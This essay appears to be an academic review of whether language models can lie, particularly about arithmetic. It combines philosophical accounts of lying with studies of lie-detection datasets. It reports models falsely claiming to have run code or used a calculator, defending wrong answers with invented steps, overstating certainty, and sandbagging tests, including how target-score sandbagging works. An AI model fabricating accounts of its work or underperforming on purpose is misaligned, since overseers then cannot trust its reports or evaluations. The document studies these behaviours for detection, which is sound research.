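Even if tests of this kind show that a model had not computed 236,654 when it replied 236,254, the reply could still have been a lie. A speaker can be sure that a number is wrong without knowing which number is right, as the check by casting out nines showed. This contradicts the third premise of the argument set out at the start, that a model without the right answer can't believe its own answer is false. Whether the reply was a lie depends on what the model believed about 236,254, and philosophers disagree about how strong that belief has to be.

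### How sure a liar has to be

The traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy requires a liar to believe the statement is false and to intend the listener to believe it. It does not require the liar to know the right answer, or the statement to be false. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his captors that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, though he believes the man is with his cousins. The comrade happens to be in the cemetery, so on this definition the prisoner has lied by saying something true. A model could do the same if it miscalculated the product as 236,254, changed the hundreds digit to mislead the user and happened to write the correct product, 236,654.

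The definition works less well for speakers who are unsure. In *Lying and Certainty*, Marsili imagines a political leader, George, who tells a journalist that Iraq has weapons of mass destruction. If George is certain that it has none, he lies. If he thinks it probably has them, he overstates his confidence but does not lie. If he thinks it probably has none, most people would say he lies, even though he does not fully believe his statement is false.

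Marsili discusses two revised definitions of lying by the philosopher Thomas Carson. The stricter one requires a liar to believe that the statement is at least probably false, while the looser one requires only that the liar not believe it to be true. Seana Shiffrin's view is similar to the looser one. She holds that people lie when they are agnostic about a claim but assert it without qualification. Marsili objects that this counts speakers with no opinion at all as liars, whereas he would call their statements misleading. He proposes that a liar must be more confident that the statement is false than that it is true.

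Krauss (2017), in *Lying, risk and accuracy*, starts from the harm that lies do. He describes a speaker's confidence as a credence, a number from 0 (certain that a claim is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). On his account, a liar must expect the statement to make a trusting listener's credence less accurate. In one of his cases, a speaker has a credence of 0.51 in a claim and the listener has 0.5. The speaker asserts the claim without qualification, and the listener moves to 0.8. By the speaker's own estimate, the listener was almost exactly right before and is now far too confident.

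Krauss does not commit himself to one measure of accuracy, but squared error is a common choice. If the speaker's credence is *r* and the listener's is *c*, the speaker expects the listener's error to be:

*r*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *r*)*c*²

With *r* at 0.51, the expected error rises from 0.25 when *c* is 0.5 to about 0.33 when *c* is 0.8. The speaker therefore meets Krauss's condition by saying something it thinks slightly more likely to be true than false. Benton replied that this condition groups liars with some people who are trying to tell the truth. In a later reply, Marsili kept his comparative condition and said the blame for a lie depends on how badly the speaker violates a norm of sincerity.

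These accounts agree about a model that is sure of its answer and about one that deliberately picks a wrong number, but they disagree about the cases in between. The table shows whether a direct answer of 236,254 would meet each belief condition. Meeting the condition is necessary for a lie but may not be sufficient.

| What a liar must believe | Model is sure of 236,254 | Best guess, 30% confident | No opinion | Chosen as a wrong answer |
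|---|---|---|---|---|
| The statement is false (traditional) | No | No | No | Yes |
| Nothing, as long as it does not believe the statement true (Carson's looser condition) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The statement is more likely false than true (Marsili) | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Trusting the statement will make the listener less accurate (Krauss) | No | Yes, if the user trusts it fully | Unclear | Yes |

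When a question has thousands of possible answers, a model's best guess at a product can be 236,254 even if it gives that number only a 30% chance of being right. A model that gives this answer is doing its best, but it is also stating something it considers more likely false than true. This can't happen with yes-or-no questions, because the more likely answer always has at least a 50% chance of being right.

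So Marsili's condition can't by itself separate liars from honest guessers on open questions. That takes other conditions for lying, such as intending to mislead or making an assertion, which the guesser may not meet. Marsili points out that "Perhaps Plato will quit smoking tomorrow" is only a supposition, so someone who says it insincerely has not lied. A model told to reply with the number alone can't add "perhaps". Its answer may still be only a supposition if the user understands that it is a guess, but a user who expects the reliability of a calculator will take it as an assertion.

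Requiring an intention to deceive causes a separate problem in experiments. A researcher who tells a model to give a wrong product will not believe the reply, so it may deceive nobody. Many philosophers no longer require this intention. They argue, for example, that a frightened witness who gives false testimony lies even if he does not want anyone to believe it. According to *Gradual Lies* (2026), Krauss's account depends on denying that such bald-faced lies are lies. On either view, a speaker who sincerely believes its answer has not lied.

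### Lying without the right answer

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt wrote in *On Bullshit* (1988), "It is impossible for someone to lie unless he thinks he knows the truth." Marsili's *Lying: Knowledge or Belief?* quotes a similar claim from Sartre, "A man does not lie about what he is ignorant of." If Frankfurt and Sartre mean that a liar must have the right answer, a model that has not computed an answer can't lie about it.

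A speaker can lie about an answer without knowing the correct one. Anyone who has worked out only that the product of 347 and 682 ends in 4 knows that 236,655 is wrong. A model in that position that tells a user the product is 236,655, intending the user to believe it, meets all the traditional conditions for a lie.

Frankfurt could reply that this speaker thinks it knows a truth, namely that the product is not 236,655. On that reading his claim is correct, but it no longer requires the speaker to have the right answer. One of his examples supports this weaker reading. Fania Pascal, recovering from an operation, told Ludwig Wittgenstein that she felt like a run-over dog, and he objected that she did not know what a run-over dog feels like. Frankfurt says that she would have been lying if she had actually felt quite good. She knew that such a dog does not feel good, even though she knew little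 else about how it feels.

A speaker may not even need to know the product's last digit to believe that its answer is false. A six-digit number picked at random has a 1 in 900,000 chance of being the product. If a model limits itself to numbers from 236,000 to 239,999 that end in 4, it still has 400 to choose from. It can reasonably believe that its pick is wrong, much as someone with a lottery ticket can believe that the ticket will lose.

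Some philosophers hold that a liar must know, not just believe, that the statement is false. The lottery comparison is a problem for them because many philosophers deny that anyone can know before the draw that a ticket will lose, however long the odds. If lying requires knowledge, answering 236,655 could be a lie because simple arithmetic rules it out, but answering with a random number might not be. Ben Holguín, who defends this requirement, classifies statements made without such knowledge as bullshit. Even his requirement can be met by a speaker who knows that an answer is false but doesn't know the right one.

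Marsili gives good reasons to reject the knowledge requirement. In one case, a host is fairly confident, but not sure, that he put nutmeg in a curry. He tells a guest with a mild intolerance that he put none in, because he can't be bothered to cook something else. In another, a boy believes he has 20 liras in a hidden pocket but says he doesn't have the 15 he owes. He doesn't know that some of the money has fallen through a hole. Both seem to be lying, although neither knows his statement is false.

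Stokke and Fallis (2025), in *Bullshitters and Ordinary Liars*, describe children who send a stranger the wrong way to the library for fun. The children want the stranger to believe something false and don't much mind what, whereas most liars want the listener to believe a particular claim that happens to be false. A model that follows an instruction to give any wrong product has a similar aim to the children's. The children in the story know where the library is, but they could send the stranger up the hill even if they knew only that the library was not there.

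The third premise therefore fails for a model that intends to give a wrong answer. Such a model can lie about a product it has never computed, and in that case a probe for 236,654 in its activations will find nothing. A researcher would instead need evidence that the model believed the number it was about to write was wrong.

### How the answer format matters

*Lying more or less* opens with Montaigne's remark that truth has one face, but its opposite has a hundred thousand forms. If falsehood also had only one, he wrote, we could believe the opposite of whatever a liar said. A six-digit product has 899,999 wrong six-digit answers, and a speaker can choose one without knowing the right one. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so a speaker who believes one answer is false must also believe the other is true.

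Suppose a user asks whether 347 × 682 is more than 236,600. The correct answer is "yes", because the product is 236,654. Rounding to 350 × 680 gives 238,000, which also suggests "yes", but a margin of 1,400 is small for such a rough estimate. A speaker who realises this and has not done the multiplication cannot believe that either answer is false. If it says "no" hoping to mislead the user, it has tried to lie but has not said anything it believes to be false. If it did this on many questions as close as this one, it would accidentally tell the truth about half the time.

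To do better, the speaker would have to correct the estimate. Rounding 347 up to 350 adds 3 × 682 = 2,046, and rounding 682 down to 680 then removes 2 × 350 = 700. The estimate of 238,000 is therefore 1,346 too high, and the exact product is 236,654. The speaker can now lie by saying "no", but only because it has worked out the product.

The weaker belief conditions give different results when a speaker leans slightly towards "yes", with a credence of 0.55. Answering "no" meets Marsili's condition, though only just. On Carson's looser condition, both answers count as insincere, because the speaker believes neither. A speaker who had to choose one would then be insincere even when giving its best guess, which is a good reason to prefer Marsili's condition for questions like this.

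Multiple-choice questions fall between these two formats. A speaker with no information about the product can expect a blind pick to be wrong 75% of the time with four options and 90% of the time with ten. Any pick, honest or not, then meets Marsili's condition, while the traditional definition requires more than a 75% chance of being wrong.

The particular options can matter more than their number. Suppose a model knows only that the correct answer ends in 4. If the options are 236,654, 236,651, 236,655 and 236,657, it can rule out the last three, so it can lie by choosing any of them. If the options are 235,754, 236,254, 236,654 and 237,154, it can't rule out any. The model has done the same arithmetic in both cases, but it can confidently believe an option is false only in the first.

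### Failed attempts, deliberate falsehoods and indifference

A speaker can also give a wrong answer without caring whether it is right. Frankfurt calls this bullshit. He argues that a liar pays attention to the truth to steer people away from it, whereas a bullshitter says whatever suits their purpose and may turn out to be right. Frankfurt later accepted that lying and bullshitting can overlap. An advertiser may not care what is true and still know that a particular claim is false.

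A wrong direct answer to a reasoning-only question can therefore arise in three ways:

- **A failed attempt.** The model computes what it can and gets a carry wrong. It has made a mistake.
- **A deliberate falsehood.** The model writes a number because it takes that number to be wrong. If it means to mislead the user, it has lied.
- **Indifference.** The model writes six plausible digits because the prompt calls for a number, and their accuracy plays no part. On the traditional definition this is not a lie, but on Carson's looser condition it can be.

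Frankfurt's complaint about bullshitters is that they are not even trying to get things right. A pupil who has one second to multiply two numbers and gives her best estimate is trying, so she is not indifferent. A prompt that demands an immediate product therefore does not necessarily lead to bullshit, even though Frankfurt says that bullshit is unavoidable when circumstances force people to talk about things they don't know.

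Stokke and Fallis propose that speakers are indifferent to the truth if they would make the same statement, for the same reasons, whether they believed it or not. One of their examples is a Fourth of July speaker who tells the story of George Washington and the cherry tree to look patriotic. She believes the story is false, so she is lying, but she would have told it for the same reason if she had believed it.

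Researchers could adapt this test by adding a note to the prompt that gives the product. One version of the note would give the correct number, 236,654, and another would give 236,254 as if it were correct. The three sources of error should lead to different replies:

| What the model is doing | Reply when the note gives 236,654 | Reply when the note gives 236,254 |
|---|---|---|
| Trying to be right | 236,654 | 236,254 |
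| Trying to be wrong | Some other number | Some other number |
| Answering indifferently | Unrelated to the note | Unrelated to the note |

The test has two weaknesses. An indifferent model might copy the note because that is the easiest way to produce a number, which would make it look as if it were trying to be right. The note also gives the model information it lacked before, so the results show how the model treats a known answer under that prompt. That is only indirect evidence about how it produced its original reply.

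Comparing a model's errors with those it makes under neutral prompts can also help to distinguish failed attempts to answer correctly from deliberate falsehoods. An indifferent model might give much the same reply to many different questions. The Llama model that kept choosing E or F when Cacioli told it to underperform may have been indifferent in this way, or it may have been trying clumsily to be wrong.

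An indifferent model that writes the first number it favours may give the same wrong answer as one that tried and failed. Both could write 236,254 because of the same faulty carry, and the answer wouldn't show which had happened. A model could also compute the first two digits and the last one but fill in the rest with whatever looks plausible. The time a person takes gives some indication of how hard they tried, but a model runs the same number of layers for every token, so its speed doesn't show whether it was trying. For a single direct answer under a neutral prompt, there may be no way to tell failure from indifference, but neither would be a lie on the traditional definition.

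### Choosing not to work it out

The argument's second premise was that a liar must hold the relevant belief when making the statement. Suppose a model is free to reason in writing but gives the quick answer 236,254, which it suspects is wrong and could have shown to be false in a few lines of working. Perhaps choosing not to check should not excuse it from the charge of lying.

Criminal law has a doctrine for similar cases. Many offences require that the defendant knew some fact, such as that there were drugs in the car. Courts may treat drivers who suspected this and deliberately avoided checking as if they had known. They traditionally justify this on the grounds that acting in deliberate ignorance is as culpable as acting with knowledge. The legal philosopher Alexander Sarch, who examines the practice in *Criminally Ignorant* (2019), calls this the equal culpability thesis.

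Sarch thinks the thesis is true only in some cases. As the *Review of Criminally Ignorant* explains, wilful ignorance seems less culpable when someone has a justification or excuse for it. For example, a courier who leaves a parcel sealed to respect the customer's privacy seems less culpable than a smuggler who leaves it sealed to avoid a conviction. Sarch therefore limits the doctrine to people who culpably breach a duty to reasonably inform themselves.

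The law is also unsettled on how deliberate the ignorance must be. Simons (2022) notes that neither a leading federal case, *United States v. Heredia*, nor the Model Penal Code requires proof that the defendant deliberately avoided the truth. He criticises the Supreme Court for passing over such differences in its 2011 decision in *Global-Tech*. Sarch (2017), in *Beyond Willful Ignorance*, argues that the law should also cover some people who recklessly let their ignorance continue, such as lawyers and accountants, who have an incentive not to find out about their clients' fraud.

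However, the doctrine does not undermine the second premise. Sarch writes in the subtitle of his book that the law "pretends we know what we don't", so a court can convict a wilfully ignorant driver without holding that the driver knew about the drugs. Likewise, a model that avoids working out the product may deserve as much criticism as a liar, even though it lacks the belief that a liar has.

There is still a case for calling its answer dishonest. On Charles Fried's account of lying, anyone who asserts something implicitly assures the listener that it is true. A model that states 236,254 flatly, aware that it has not checked a doubtful number, gives an assurance that it can't support. Excusing it would also reward models for not checking, much as the law can reward accountants for not asking questions. (A model that adds that it has worked the product out makes a further claim, about its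 method, which may be false in its own right.)

One reason not to call the false answer a lie is that the model is not trying to mislead the user and may well prefer to be right. Krauss reports that Benton calls an assertion negligent when the speaker does not consider whether they know it to be true. Such a speaker is careless rather than deceitful, though carelessness can still do a great deal of harm.

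The choice between "dishonest" and "careless" depends on whether the model doubted its answer. If it thought 236,254 was probably wrong and presented it as the product, it met Marsili's condition when it spoke, and we don't need to appeal to wilful ignorance. If it also meant the user to rely on the number, "dishonest" is a fair description. If it never considered whether the number was accurate, "careless" is more accurate.

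Owain Evans and colleagues avoid this question in *Truthful AI* (2021). They propose that AI systems should avoid negligent falsehoods, roughly, statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have recognised this. Negligence depends partly on how much time and computation the system could reasonably have spent on checking, and not on its motive. The system can avoid a negligent falsehood by hedging or declining to answer. A model with room for three lines of working would be negligent if it gave 236,254 without using them.

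This standard is attractive for regulation because an outsider can apply it without finding out what a model believes. It is less useful for building a lie detector, because it puts careless mistakes and deliberate falsehoods in one category. Evans and colleagues also describe AI "lies" as "falsehoods that are actively selected for". This description doesn't depend on what the model believes either, but it excludes a carrying error in arithmetic that nothing in the model's training or instructions encouraged.

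### When the model has no choice

A model that must answer directly has not chosen to remain ignorant, because the user or researcher has set its reasoning budget to zero. That weakens a charge of wilful ignorance, since the model can't have a duty to reason before answering if it has no means of doing so.

If the prompt allows, a model asked for a six-digit product can reply "about 238,000" or say that it needs to work the answer out. A model that could have done this but writes 236,254 without qualification can be criticized for claiming more precision than it has. If a researcher accepts only six digits, the model can't hedge or decline, and the researcher is responsible for getting a guess that looks like a firm answer. A developer who knows that the model gets only 4% of such products right without reasoning first is better placed to prevent the error than a user who has never tested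 it, because the developer can let the model reason first or train it to decline.

A model can lie even when it could not have given the right product. With no room to reason, it may still recognise that 236,655 has the wrong last digit, and if it gives that number to mislead the user, it is lying.

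## Can a model lie about how it got an answer?

A model can lie about how it got an answer even if the answer itself is an honest mistake. Suppose a model is asked for 347 × 682 and replies, "236,254. I checked it on a calculator, so I'm certain." Its claim to have used a calculator could be a lie, and so could its claim to be certain. A model that replies "I can't work that out" is also making a claim about its own abilities. To judge these claims, a researcher has to find out what the model believed about its tools, confidence or abilities, not only what it believed about the product.

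### Calculations that never happened

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a model making a claim much like the one about the calculator. They studied features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that often stands for a recognisable concept. The researchers drew partial maps of how features influence one another and the reply, then tested the maps by suppressing features in the model itself.

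One problem required the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't compute directly. It claimed to have used a calculator, although it had none. The map showed no sign of a real calculation, so the model was apparently guessing. Lindsey and colleagues call this bullshit in Frankfurt's sense. They admit that their method may have missed something, such as a preference for numbers near 1 and −1, which are the most common values of a cosine.

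In another version, the user said they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model still had to multiply the cosine by 5, so it divided 4 by 5 and gave the cosine as 0.8. (With the angle in radians, the cosine is about 0.755.) When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model's working consistently led to the new one. Hints did not have this effect on a problem that needed the square root of 0.64, which the model could compute. So the written steps for the cosine looked like a calculation but came from the user's answer.

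A model can also misdescribe how it reached a correct answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave 36 + 59 as 95, then explained that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. According to the map, one set of features estimated that the sum was near 92 while another, in parallel, used a memorised table to find that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. The model combined these to get 95.

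These are a few selected cases, and Lindsey and colleagues say their maps give satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases show that a model's account of how it got an answer can be false, but not how often this happens.

### Invented code runs

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, reported similar claims by OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before it replies, in *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025). In Transluce's tests, o3 had no tool for running code, yet it often told users that it had run some. In one conversation, a user asked for a random prime number, and o3 claimed to have generated one and tested it with a program. When the user pointed out that the number was not prime, o3 blamed a copying error instead of admitting that it had not run a program.

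Halstead and Westover gave a related model, o3-mini, a short program for finding prime factors and told it to carry out every step exactly as written for the number 6,340,427. A comment in the program describes this number as prime. If it is, the program tries every divisor from 2 to 2,518, far more steps than a model is likely to write out. The prompt also told the model to check afterwards whether it had skipped steps or given up early. Halstead and Westover say that difficult requests like this often reveal intentional deception in a model's written reasoning. Without such reasoning, they say, it can be unclear whether a false claim comes from deception, a wish to please the user or an ordinary error.

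### Whether the model could have known

One defence of these models is that they can't observe their own processing, so when they describe it falsely they are inventing an account rather than concealing the truth. The addition example supports this. Lindsey and colleagues point out that a model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learns to add through a separate process. Its explanation therefore may not match its method. A model that says it carried the 1 may have no information to the contrary, in which case it does not believe its statement is false.

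The defence is much weaker when a model falsely claims to have used a calculator or run code. A tool call would normally appear in the text the model can read, so the model can know that it hasn't made one without observing its own layers. A researcher could ask in the same conversation, under a neutral prompt, which tools the model has and whether it has used any. If it reliably answers that it has none, it had the information to avoid the false claim. That doesn't prove it used this information when it made the claim.

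It is harder to judge whether a model is lying when it describes its past reasoning. Transluce suggested that o3 might invent its accounts partly because OpenAI's models could not see their reasoning from earlier turns. When a user later asks how the model found a number, it may no longer have access to the steps. It could still say that it doesn't know, so confidently claiming that it ran a program is careless at best.

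The best evidence of a lie would be written reasoning in which the model writes that it has not run the program, followed immediately by a reply claiming that it has. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) warns against treating written reasoning as a sufficient explanation of what a model does. But the researcher needs much less than a full explanation here, because the reply contradicts a statement that the model could read when it wrote the reply.

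Training may also improve what models report. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early method for training models to report when they break instructions or take unintended shortcuts. If a trained model can report a shortcut accurately, the model before that training may have had the same information, but it may have had no way to use it in a report.

### Defending a wrong answer

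A model may also make false claims to support an answer it has already given. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, studied this in two models of the time, ChatGPT and GPT-4. They used three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions:

- Is this number, between 1,000 and 20,000, prime? (The answer was always yes.)
- Did any US senator represent this state and attend this college? (The answer was always no.)
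- Given 12 one-way flights among 14 cities, can a traveller get from this city to that one? (The answer was always no.)

Both models began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time, before writing any reasoning. ChatGPT was right on 39.9% of the questions and GPT-4 on 16.6%. These scores are low partly because every number in the first set was prime, so a model that tended to answer "No" would get almost all of that set wrong.

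After giving a wrong answer, the models always justified it. GPT-4 denied that 9,677 is prime and wrote that 13 × 745 = 9,677. But in a new session, it recognised that 13 is not a factor of 9,677. Across the three sets, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own false steps when asked about them separately, and GPT-4 identified 87%. Zhang and colleagues call this snowballing, because the first mistake leads the model to make more mistakes that are consistent with it.

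The recognition rates may overstate how well models recognise their mistakes. Every factor that a model proposes for a prime is wrong, so a model that answered "No" to every question about divisibility would appear to recognise all its mistakes. Asking about true factors as well would test whether the model can tell them from false ones.

When asked to think step by step, the models made no mistakes about senators, and their error rates fell to 10% or less on primes and 30% or less on flights. But about 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers contained a step that it could recognise as false when asked about it separately.

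Newer models still have related problems. *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) found that when a reasoning model reflects on an early false claim, it can become more confident in that claim. *MM-Snowball* (2026) found that after a questioner in a conversation about an image mentioned something that was not in it, models' later answers tended to match the false conversation instead of the image. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), models often failed to challenge false statements in users' questions, even ones they could identify as false when asked to check them. This gap between recognizing and challenging false statements was smaller for Qwen 3.5 models than for the others. In the last two studies, the questioner made the first error, so the results don't show how often current models defend their own mistakes.

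### Are the false steps lies?

GPT-4's first answer about 9,677 was probably an honest mistake, since it had to answer before doing any written work. The factorization that followed could still be a lie if GPT-4 believed it was false while writing it. GPT-4 rejected 13 as a factor in another session, but that doesn't establish that it believed the factorization was false. It may have had the information but failed to use it, as people do with "dreamt".

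The false factorization also looks like a failed calculation. Dividing 9,677 by 13 gives about 744.4, so 745 is close, but 13 × 745 is 9,685. In another example, GPT-4 wrote that 10,733 is 3 × 3,577, which is actually 10,731. In both cases, it may have estimated the second factor and overlooked the remainder. After denying that a number is prime, a model also has reason to expect factors, and might sincerely accept a pair that nearly works.

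Alternatively, the model may write whatever fits its first answer, whether or not it is true. Something similar happened when Cox and colleagues steered models towards the opposite answer and some invented a premise to support it. Those models were not necessarily hiding a better answer, since the steering may also have changed what they treated as true.

A researcher could stop the reply just after "13 × 745 = 9,677" and ask whether the step is correct. If GPT-4 rejects the step while its first answer is still in the conversation, the information was available to it there. If it rejects the step only after the researcher deletes the opening "No", the first answer has influenced its reply to the check. In that case, GPT-4 may have come to believe the false step or may be defending it deliberately, and a researcher would need evidence from its activations to tell which. If it had noticed that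 dividing 9,677 by 13 leaves a remainder and written the equation anyway to persuade the user, the equation would be a lie, even though the first answer was an honest mistake.

A mismatch between a model's reasoning and its final answer can also make the model look deceptive when it may not be. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) describes a model whose reasoning named Freddie Keppard as the founder of the band the Red Hot Peppers, but whose final answer was Fred Hager. The model had also written that it wasn't completely sure, and it had no obvious reason to mislead anyone.

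### "I am certain"

A claim of certainty is about the speaker's own confidence, so it can be a lie even when the answer is right. If the model thinks its guess of 236,654 has a 30% chance of being correct but says "I'm certain", its claim of certainty is false even though the number is correct. To judge such a claim, a researcher needs to know how well models can predict their own success.

In the best-known early study, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to predict, before seeing any particular answer, whether they would answer a question correctly. The models did this reasonably well but struggled on unfamiliar tasks.

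Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, compared two ways of making this prediction for six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They asked each model how likely it was to answer correctly, and they applied a probe to its activations at the end of the question. They trained the probe only on trivia. The table shows the range of AUC across the six models, where 0.5 is no better than guessing:

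| Questions | Stated confidence | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.50 to 0.64 | 0.73 to 0.83 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.50 to 0.91 | 0.78 to 0.86 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.50 to 0.60 | 0.50 to 0.60 |

On trivia, the models' activations predicted success better than their stated confidence did. Neither worked well on the word problems, which many models can solve only with written reasoning. Probes trained on the word problems did somewhat better, so the models may have had some relevant information in another form. Success may also become easier to predict once a model starts to reason. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that probes could predict it within the first few tokens.

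More capable models are not reliably better at predicting whether they will succeed. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their chances on 1,140 Python tasks before attempting them. They set the reasoning budget to zero so that a model could not solve the task in hidden reasoning before giving its estimate. Every model was overconfident, though most did better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail. Only the Claude models showed a trend of improvement with general ability. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) likewise found that models were overconfident about longer tasks that require tools. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) reports that reasoning models are no better than others at predicting their own success.

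A wrong answer given with great confidence is therefore weak evidence of a lie, since the model may really expect to be right. Barkan and colleagues also found a way to check whether models act on the confidence they report. They offered each model a series of nine tasks, paying $1 for success and charging $1 for failure. If *p* is the probability of success, the expected profit from accepting is:

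*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1

A model maximizing expected profit should accept a task whenever *p* is above 0.5. The models' choices were roughly rational given the probabilities they reported, apart from some risk aversion, but those probabilities were too high, so they accepted too many tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned from its failures and came to accept only about half of the tasks, which was the right share, while GPT-4.1 barely changed and made almost no profit.

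The same offer could test a model's claim to be certain of the answer to 347 × 682. A model that gets only 4% of such products right when it answers directly would lose an average of 92 cents each time it accepted. If it accepts anyway, its claim is probably sincere, though unwarranted. If it declines under a neutral prompt, the claim is suspect. Caution doesn't explain the refusal, because someone who is certain of an answer sees no risk in betting on it.

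### "I can't work that out"

If the model in the running example has no room to write out its reasoning, it is right to say that it can't work out the product. The same statement is false when the model has room for 60 tokens of reasoning, though it may still be sincere if the model underestimates what it can do with a few written steps or thinks the question is about an immediate answer.

A researcher would therefore have to ask the model separately how well it expects to do with reasoning and without it. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) includes a similar test for ethical dilemmas, in which a model gives its immediate judgement, predicts what it would conclude after detailed reasoning, and then does the reasoning. For arithmetic, a researcher could ask the model to predict whether its answer with reasoning would be correct.

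Some false denials may result from a poor sense of what the model knows. Lindsey and colleagues found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that lead it to decline a question and seem to be active by default. Familiar names suppress them. When the user asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model recognised the name and answered "Basketball". When the researchers suppressed the features for known answers, the model sometimes gave replies such as "Hypothetical" instead. It had not acquired any reason to deceive, so this was a failure to answer without a lie. (The researchers needed strong interventions to get these effects, and think they have found only part of the mechanism.)

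Familiarity can also mislead in the other direction. When asked to name a paper written by the researcher Andrej Karpathy, the same model gave a well-known one that he had not written. His name was familiar enough to partly suppress the model's tendency to decline, even though it didn't have the answer.

A model may also claim that it can't do something its developer has trained it not to do. *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (2025) examined refusals such as "this is not functionally possible" in a long conversation. Because the model performed normally on other topics, the paper concludes that it was avoiding certain subjects rather than lacking information. That is weak evidence, since a model can be good at one subject and bad at another. Even if the conclusion is right, the model may have learned the wording of the refusal without any belief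 about what it could do.

A deliberate denial is easier to imagine in sandbagging, where a model performs below its ability on a test. Barkan and colleagues point out that aiming for a particular score requires a model to know which questions it can answer. Suppose a model aims for 50 out of 100. It expects to get 80 right, so it deliberately answers 30 of those wrong. But suppose it would have got only 60 right, all of them among those 80. If it chose the 30 at random, it would score about 38. Barkan and colleagues expect current models to miss their targets noticeably for this reason, which could help researchers detect sandbagging.

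A researcher could test a single claim of "I can't work that out" by offering the model the same bet under a neutral prompt, with 60 tokens for reasoning. The claim is probably a lie if the model accepts the bet, predicts success and gets the product right, but denies the ability whenever a prompt gives it a reason to appear weak. The researcher would learn much less from a refusal to bet, because a cautious model may decline even when it thinks it will probably succeed.

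## How do existing lie datasets decide what the model knew?

Researchers who build lie detectors need thousands of labelled examples, so they usually rely on a quick check. They ask a model a question under a neutral prompt, then again under one that applies pressure. If it answers correctly the first time and wrongly the second, they label the second answer a lie.

Comparing a model's answers under neutral and pressured prompts works well for 7 × 8. For 347 × 682, the label depends on how much the model could write before answering. If the neutral prompt lets it reason, it reaches 236,654. If the pressured prompt then requires an immediate answer, the model may write 236,254 only because it had no room to do the multiplication, and the dataset will record a lie. A fair comparison has to give the model the same room to reason under both prompts.

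### Checking with a neutral question

In *How to Catch an AI Liar*, Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) built an early lie detector using more than 20,000 questions. They counted a model as knowing an answer if it gave that answer once when asked the plain question. Their maths questions were short word problems, such as how many T-shirts are in each package if 14 packages hold 70. They accepted any reply that contained the right answer, so a model could write out some working first and still pass.

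Seventeen of the prompts used to produce lies simply told the model to lie, and nine more also showed it how to think before lying. In one example, the model thinks that the capital of Spain is Madrid, remembers that it is supposed to lie, and says Berlin. These nine prompts made GPT-3.5 lie considerably more often. They also let it reason before answering, which it may not have done in the knowledge check.

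Extra reasoning during the lie does little harm to the labels. If a model fails the check because it needed to reason, the researchers leave the question out and lose a possible lie, but they don't mislabel a mistake. A mistake can be labelled a lie when the model reasons during the check but answers directly under pressure. This could have happened with the 17 simpler prompts, although GPT-3.5 can probably divide 70 by 14 without writing out any steps. The risk would have been much greater with the longer problems in GSM8K, because GPT-3.5 could solve few of them without written reasoning.

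Pacchiardi and colleagues also included questions whose answers they put in the prompt, so that the model had nothing to work out. One prompt gives 9 as the 807th decimal digit of the natural logarithm of 13, and another gives 3/2 as the integral of x²/√(x² + 9) from 1 to 2. They treat any answer that differs from the one in the prompt as an unambiguous lie. The integral is about 0.68, so a model that could compute it would have had good reason to doubt the prompt, but GPT-3.5 probably accepted the number it was given.

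*The MASK Benchmark* requires more evidence of belief. It puts the neutral question to the model three times and, for yes-or-no claims, adds two indirect questions about related details. If the model's answers disagree, or it says it doesn't know, MASK classifies it as having "no belief" and doesn't count anything it says under pressure as a lie. Suppose a model answers directly three times and gives the product of 347 and 682 as 236,254, then 236,854, then 236,654. MASK would find no belief, which is sensible if the model was guessing.

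This class affects how the scores should be read, because a model can score well on honesty by having few stable beliefs to contradict. A 1-billion-parameter version of Llama had the lowest lie rate in the benchmark, at 13.0%, but was accurate on only 23.4% of the examples.

Repeating the question doesn't help if the model is allowed to write out its working every time. It would answer 236,654 three times, and the researchers would record a firm belief that the model may not have when it must reply at once. Some of MASK's pressured prompts demand a plain yes or no. MASK does not report whether models could reason as much in those prompts as in the ones that tested their beliefs, but most of its questions are about facts and statistics, which models mainly recall.

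Liars' Bench, a collection of lies that Kretschmar and colleagues published in 2025, includes multiple-choice questions from WMDP, the set with the unreliable answer key. According to *Did you lie?*, by Alan Cooney, David Africa and Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute, an answer in this part counts as a lie if the model answers correctly under several harmless phrasings of the question but incorrectly when the user mentions a harmful purpose. Using several phrasings makes it less likely that lucky guesses are mistaken for knowledge, because a model that guesses among four options has only a 1 in 64 chance of getting three phrasings right.

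*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) includes an early version of one pressured question. The user claims to be making a biological weapon and tells the model to reply with only a single letter, so the suspected lie is a direct answer. Comparing it with the model's answers to harmless phrasings is fair only if those phrasings also demanded a single letter.

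Cooney and colleagues had another model review the labels for Llama 3.3 70B. The reviewing model's judgments differed from the official answer in 13% of the examples marked honest and 34% of those marked as lies. Errors in the answer key were therefore more common among the supposed lies.

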